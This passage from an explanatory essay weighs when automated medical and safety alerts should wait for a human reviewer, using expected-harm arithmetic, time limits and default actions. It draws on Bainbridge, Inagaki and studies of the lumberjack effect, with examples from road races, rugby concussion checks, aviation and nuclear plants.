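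In an invented example, 20 of 100 alerts are correct. A needless intervention causes 1 unit of harm, a wrong dismissal causes 20, and delay causes none. Without a reviewer, the 80 false alerts cause 80 units of harm. A reviewer who lets through a fifth of them prevents 64 of those units. If she also dismisses 10 per cent of the true alerts, two people go untreated, which causes 40 units of harm, so patients are still better off with her. If she dismisses 20 per cent, four people go untreated, which causes 80 units, and patients are worse off than they would be without a reviewer.

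The table gives the same results per alert and adds an emergency, in which delay costs 5 units in each true case.

| Reviewer | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 10% of true cases; delay is harmless | 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.40 | Review |
| Dismisses 20% of true cases; delay is harmless | 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.80 | Act at once |
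| Makes no mistakes; delay costs 5 units | 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.00 | Act at once |

In the first two rows, the reviewer breaks even when she dismisses 16 per cent of true cases. That standard is hard to meet, given that rugby's doctors sent 23 per cent of concussed players back to play after a full assessment.

The result also depends on how often the alerts are right. The reviewer who dismisses 10 per cent of true cases does better than automatic action when p is below about 29 per cent, and better than ignoring every alert when p is above about 1 per cent. These limits correspond to Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. For the reviewer who dismisses 20 per cent, the upper limit falls to about 17 per cent.

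At the hypothetical road race, 27 per cent of alerts were right on the hot day and 3.5 per cent on the cool day. With the same invented harm values, the better reviewer would prevent 39 units of harm and cause 36 on the hot day, so her review would do little good. On the cool day she would prevent 40 and cause about 4. The organisers might therefore want a doctor to review alerts in mild weather and the system to act without her in extreme heat, even though the doctor and the system are the same on both days.

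### When time runs out

In the table's emergency, even a perfect reviewer can be too slow. Suppose the 5 units of harm build up at 1 unit a minute while a doctor runs to the patient. A doctor who makes no mistakes is worth waiting for if she arrives within four minutes. One who lets through a fifth of false alerts and dismisses a tenth of true cases must arrive within 72 seconds to be worth waiting for.

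Aborting a takeoff is a well-studied example from aviation. If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot has only a second or two to recognise the alert, decide what to do and start braking. The standard rule is to stop below a critical speed, V1, and otherwise to take off and make an emergency landing. But the sensor can give a false alert, a burst tyre can feel like an engine failure, and the pilot may hesitate.

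In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) mathematically analyzes the expected losses after such an alert and finds that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. Close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

Clearer displays help but may not be enough. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should abort takeoff before the decision speed, V1, and continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message under extreme time pressure. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments he ran with two colleagues, improving the display did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between the pilot and the computer did.

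A race could shift authority in a similar way. The doctor might decide how to respond to a reading of 40.0 °C, while the system would start the pump immediately at 41.5 °C. At the higher temperature, heat stroke is more likely and delay is more dangerous, which strengthens the case for automatic action.

### Dividing one intervention into two

Designers can split an intervention, automating a low-risk, reversible first step and leaving the more consequential one to a person. The pump could start cooling the runner at once, for instance, while the doctor decides whether she has to leave the race. If the alert is correct, her treatment isn't delayed, and a false alert does her little harm before the doctor arrives.

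In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave similar advice for industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. Operators can shut it down themselves if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant.

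Rugby union's present rule also splits the intervention into removal and return. Under its earlier on-field check, m was probably high, and the F that the doctor could avoid was only a short absence from the match.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a needless intervention as equally bad whether or not the person agreed to it. A runner who has refused automatic cooling can object to it even if cooling would do her more good than harm on average. Consent therefore limits the options before anyone compares their harms. An unconscious runner can't say what she wants, so organisers should ask before the race.

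It also ignores fairness between teams. Letting each club's doctor decide might minimise the total harm, but if one doctor dismisses 10 per cent of correct alerts and another 30 per cent, players with the same injury get different treatment, and the second club keeps more of its players on the field. A league could reasonably prefer one fixed rule for all clubs, even if it causes a few more needless removals. Money can widen the gap, and Naughton, Salmon and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence implementation within sports science*, warn that wealthier teams could buy more powerful AI and use it to extend their existing advantages.

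Reviewing alerts also takes time. If the reviewer's time counts as c units per alert, the right side of the formula becomes p(d + mH) + c. In the first row of the table, having a reviewer is better by only 0.24 units per alert, so it isn't worthwhile if c is greater than 0.24. A heavy workload also increases the other losses. If forty alerts arrive together and each takes a minute to review, the last runner waits forty minutes, and by then the doctor may be making more mistakes.

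The best design for speed may not be the best for workload. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. Staff and automation finished the tasks fastest when operators had a limited time to veto each action, but the operators' workload was lowest when the automation acted first and informed them afterwards.

Finally, people can do the arithmetic correctly and still reach different decisions because they disagree about how bad each outcome is. In the example, a reviewer who dismisses 20 per cent of true cases is worth having only if H is below 16. A coach who considers a missed case ten times as bad as a needless removal would keep that reviewer. A parent who considers it fifty times as bad would use automatic action instead, even if the reviewer dismissed only 10 per cent.

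The person at risk should have a say in these values. The *two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* combines the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease with the value that the patient places on her current health. A doctor can ask the patient about that value in a consultation, but a mouthguard can't measure how much a player values playing the rest of the match. A league could ask players as a group before the season, although it would still have to settle disagreements among them.

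### The hardest tasks are left for people

An older approach divides work by ability instead of expected harm. In 1951, the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at judgement, improvisation and recognising patterns, while machines were better at responding fast, repeating tasks and doing many things at once. Under such a list, the doctor would diagnose the runner and the pump would do the cooling.

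The list is a useful starting point, but it compares people with the machines of 1951, and software has since become much better at recognising patterns. Inagaki adds that a person who is better than a machine at a task when rested may be worse after hours of work or under time pressure. Knowing whether the person or the machine is generally better therefore doesn't settle which should decide at a particular moment.

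Other designers automate everything they can and give people the rest. Bainbridge objected that this leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. They lose the routine work that kept them in practice, but need more skill than before when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over.

People who take over from an automated system also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A race doctor who first sees a runner when the software can't interpret her readings hasn't had that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

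If software settles the easy alerts and passes on only the doubtful ones, the reviewer will make more mistakes per alert than she did when she saw them all. Designers who measured the formula's m before introducing the software would then overestimate how useful she is. Naughton and colleagues expect similar problems in sports medicine, where staff may have to supervise software after losing some of the skills needed to take over from it. Their opinion article doesn't show how large the effect would be.

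Experiments offer some support. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their earlier analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but performed worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer when the automation went beyond analysing information and helped to select an action, so even a system that only recommends an action may carry this risk.

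Professionals may cope better than these results suggest. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator and found no sign of the lumberjack effect in their performance. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the simulated plant failed, while the automation helping the operators kept working. They also point out that the operators' own ratings did fit the effect. But they concede that their 18 studies lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and they consider the question open. A hospital or club could learn more by having its staff practise without the system and recording how well they do.

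Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject calculating who should do what. They argue that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the important question is how people and machines can work together. Their argument is a good reason to measure r and m again after staff have used a system for a few months. It is a less persuasive reason not to calculate at all, because somebody still has to decide whether the pump waits for the doctor.

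### Recipient, time limit and default action

An alert should go to someone who can judge it, has the authority to act and has no stake in ignoring it. If it goes to several people, each may assume another is dealing with it, so one of them needs to be responsible, with a named substitute. The arrangement is failing if people regularly open alerts without acting on them, or if the response depends heavily on who is on duty.

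The formula gives a time limit, such as the 72 seconds in the emergency example. Designers should compare it with how long staff take to respond on a busy day. If many responses arrive after the limit, there are too few staff or they are too far away. If most approvals arrive within a second or two, the reviewer probably isn't reading the alerts.

Sometimes it is better to delay an alert. Inagaki notes that an aircraft's fire bell may stay silent during take-off until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, so that it doesn't distract the pilots at a critical time. Designers who copy this for a clinic have to be sure that patients don't get worse while the system withholds an alert.

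When the time limit passes without an answer, nobody has reviewed the alert, so the treatment threshold can determine the default action. In the invented example, 20 per cent of alerts are right, which is above the threshold of about 5 per cent, so the system should act. Some combat aircraft similarly warn the pilot to pull up and, if the pilot doesn't respond, take control to avoid hitting the ground. If most cases end in the default action, the reviewer isn't really making the decision. If the default is to wait, injuries after unanswered alerts are the clearest sign that the default is wrong.

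### Overrides and the threshold

A doctor can override the system by stopping a runner it did not flag or by ignoring an alert, and these two kinds of override need separate rules. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless intervention, the doctor should be free to stop almost any runner but may need stronger evidence to ignore an alert.

The records will show whether she uses these powers well. If most alerts are false and she never rejects one, r is close to 1 and she only adds delay. If many of the alerts she rejects prove correct, m is too high. If a club doctor's rejections are concentrated in close matches or among star players, the cause may be pressure rather than poor judgement.

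Whoever can change the alert threshold needs some independence from the match result. A coach who could raise it before a final could keep his players on the field without overruling any alerts. A committee that includes doctors and athletes could set the threshold before the season, publish its reasons and apply it to every team. Any change should prompt a new calculation of whether alerts need review, because a higher threshold usually makes each alert more likely to be right and so weakens the case for review. Warning signs include a threshold that rises after every complaint, differs between clubs without a medical reason, or changes shortly before an important match. Staff who mute the device are also, in effect, setting their own threshold.

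### Records, silent trials and missed cases

Estimating r and m requires a record of every alert, the reviewer's answer, how long she took and what later happened to the person. The record should also include what else she was doing at the time. Filling it in doesn't guarantee that she paid attention, because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Identical reasons for dozens of decisions suggest that the record has become a formality, and errors can't be calculated if outcomes are missing.

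A silent trial, like the one that could test an injury forecast, estimates p before the system acts on anyone. It doesn't estimate r or m, because nobody reviews the alerts during the trial, so the system's owners also need clinicians to judge alerts under realistic time pressure. If a system seemed accurate in the silent trial but raises many more false alerts in use, it is probably being used on different people or in different conditions.

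The trial must also include enough true cases. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses 2 of 20, her true rate could be from about 1 to 32 per cent. In the invented example, a reviewer at the low end of that range is clearly worth having, while one at the high end does more harm than good.

Reviewing alerts can't reveal cases the system never flagged, so a race would have to check its medical records for runners who became ill without an alert, and a rugby competition would have to look at concussions diagnosed after the match. If such cases accumulate, the threshold may be too high or the sensor may be missing something. A sudden fall in alerts without a similar fall in illness suggests the equipment has stopped working.

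Somebody also has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge doubted that operators would notice a failure after a long period without trouble, and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A doctor's screen with no alerts could mean that every runner is well or that the receiver has lost power, so the screen should always show how many capsules are transmitting.
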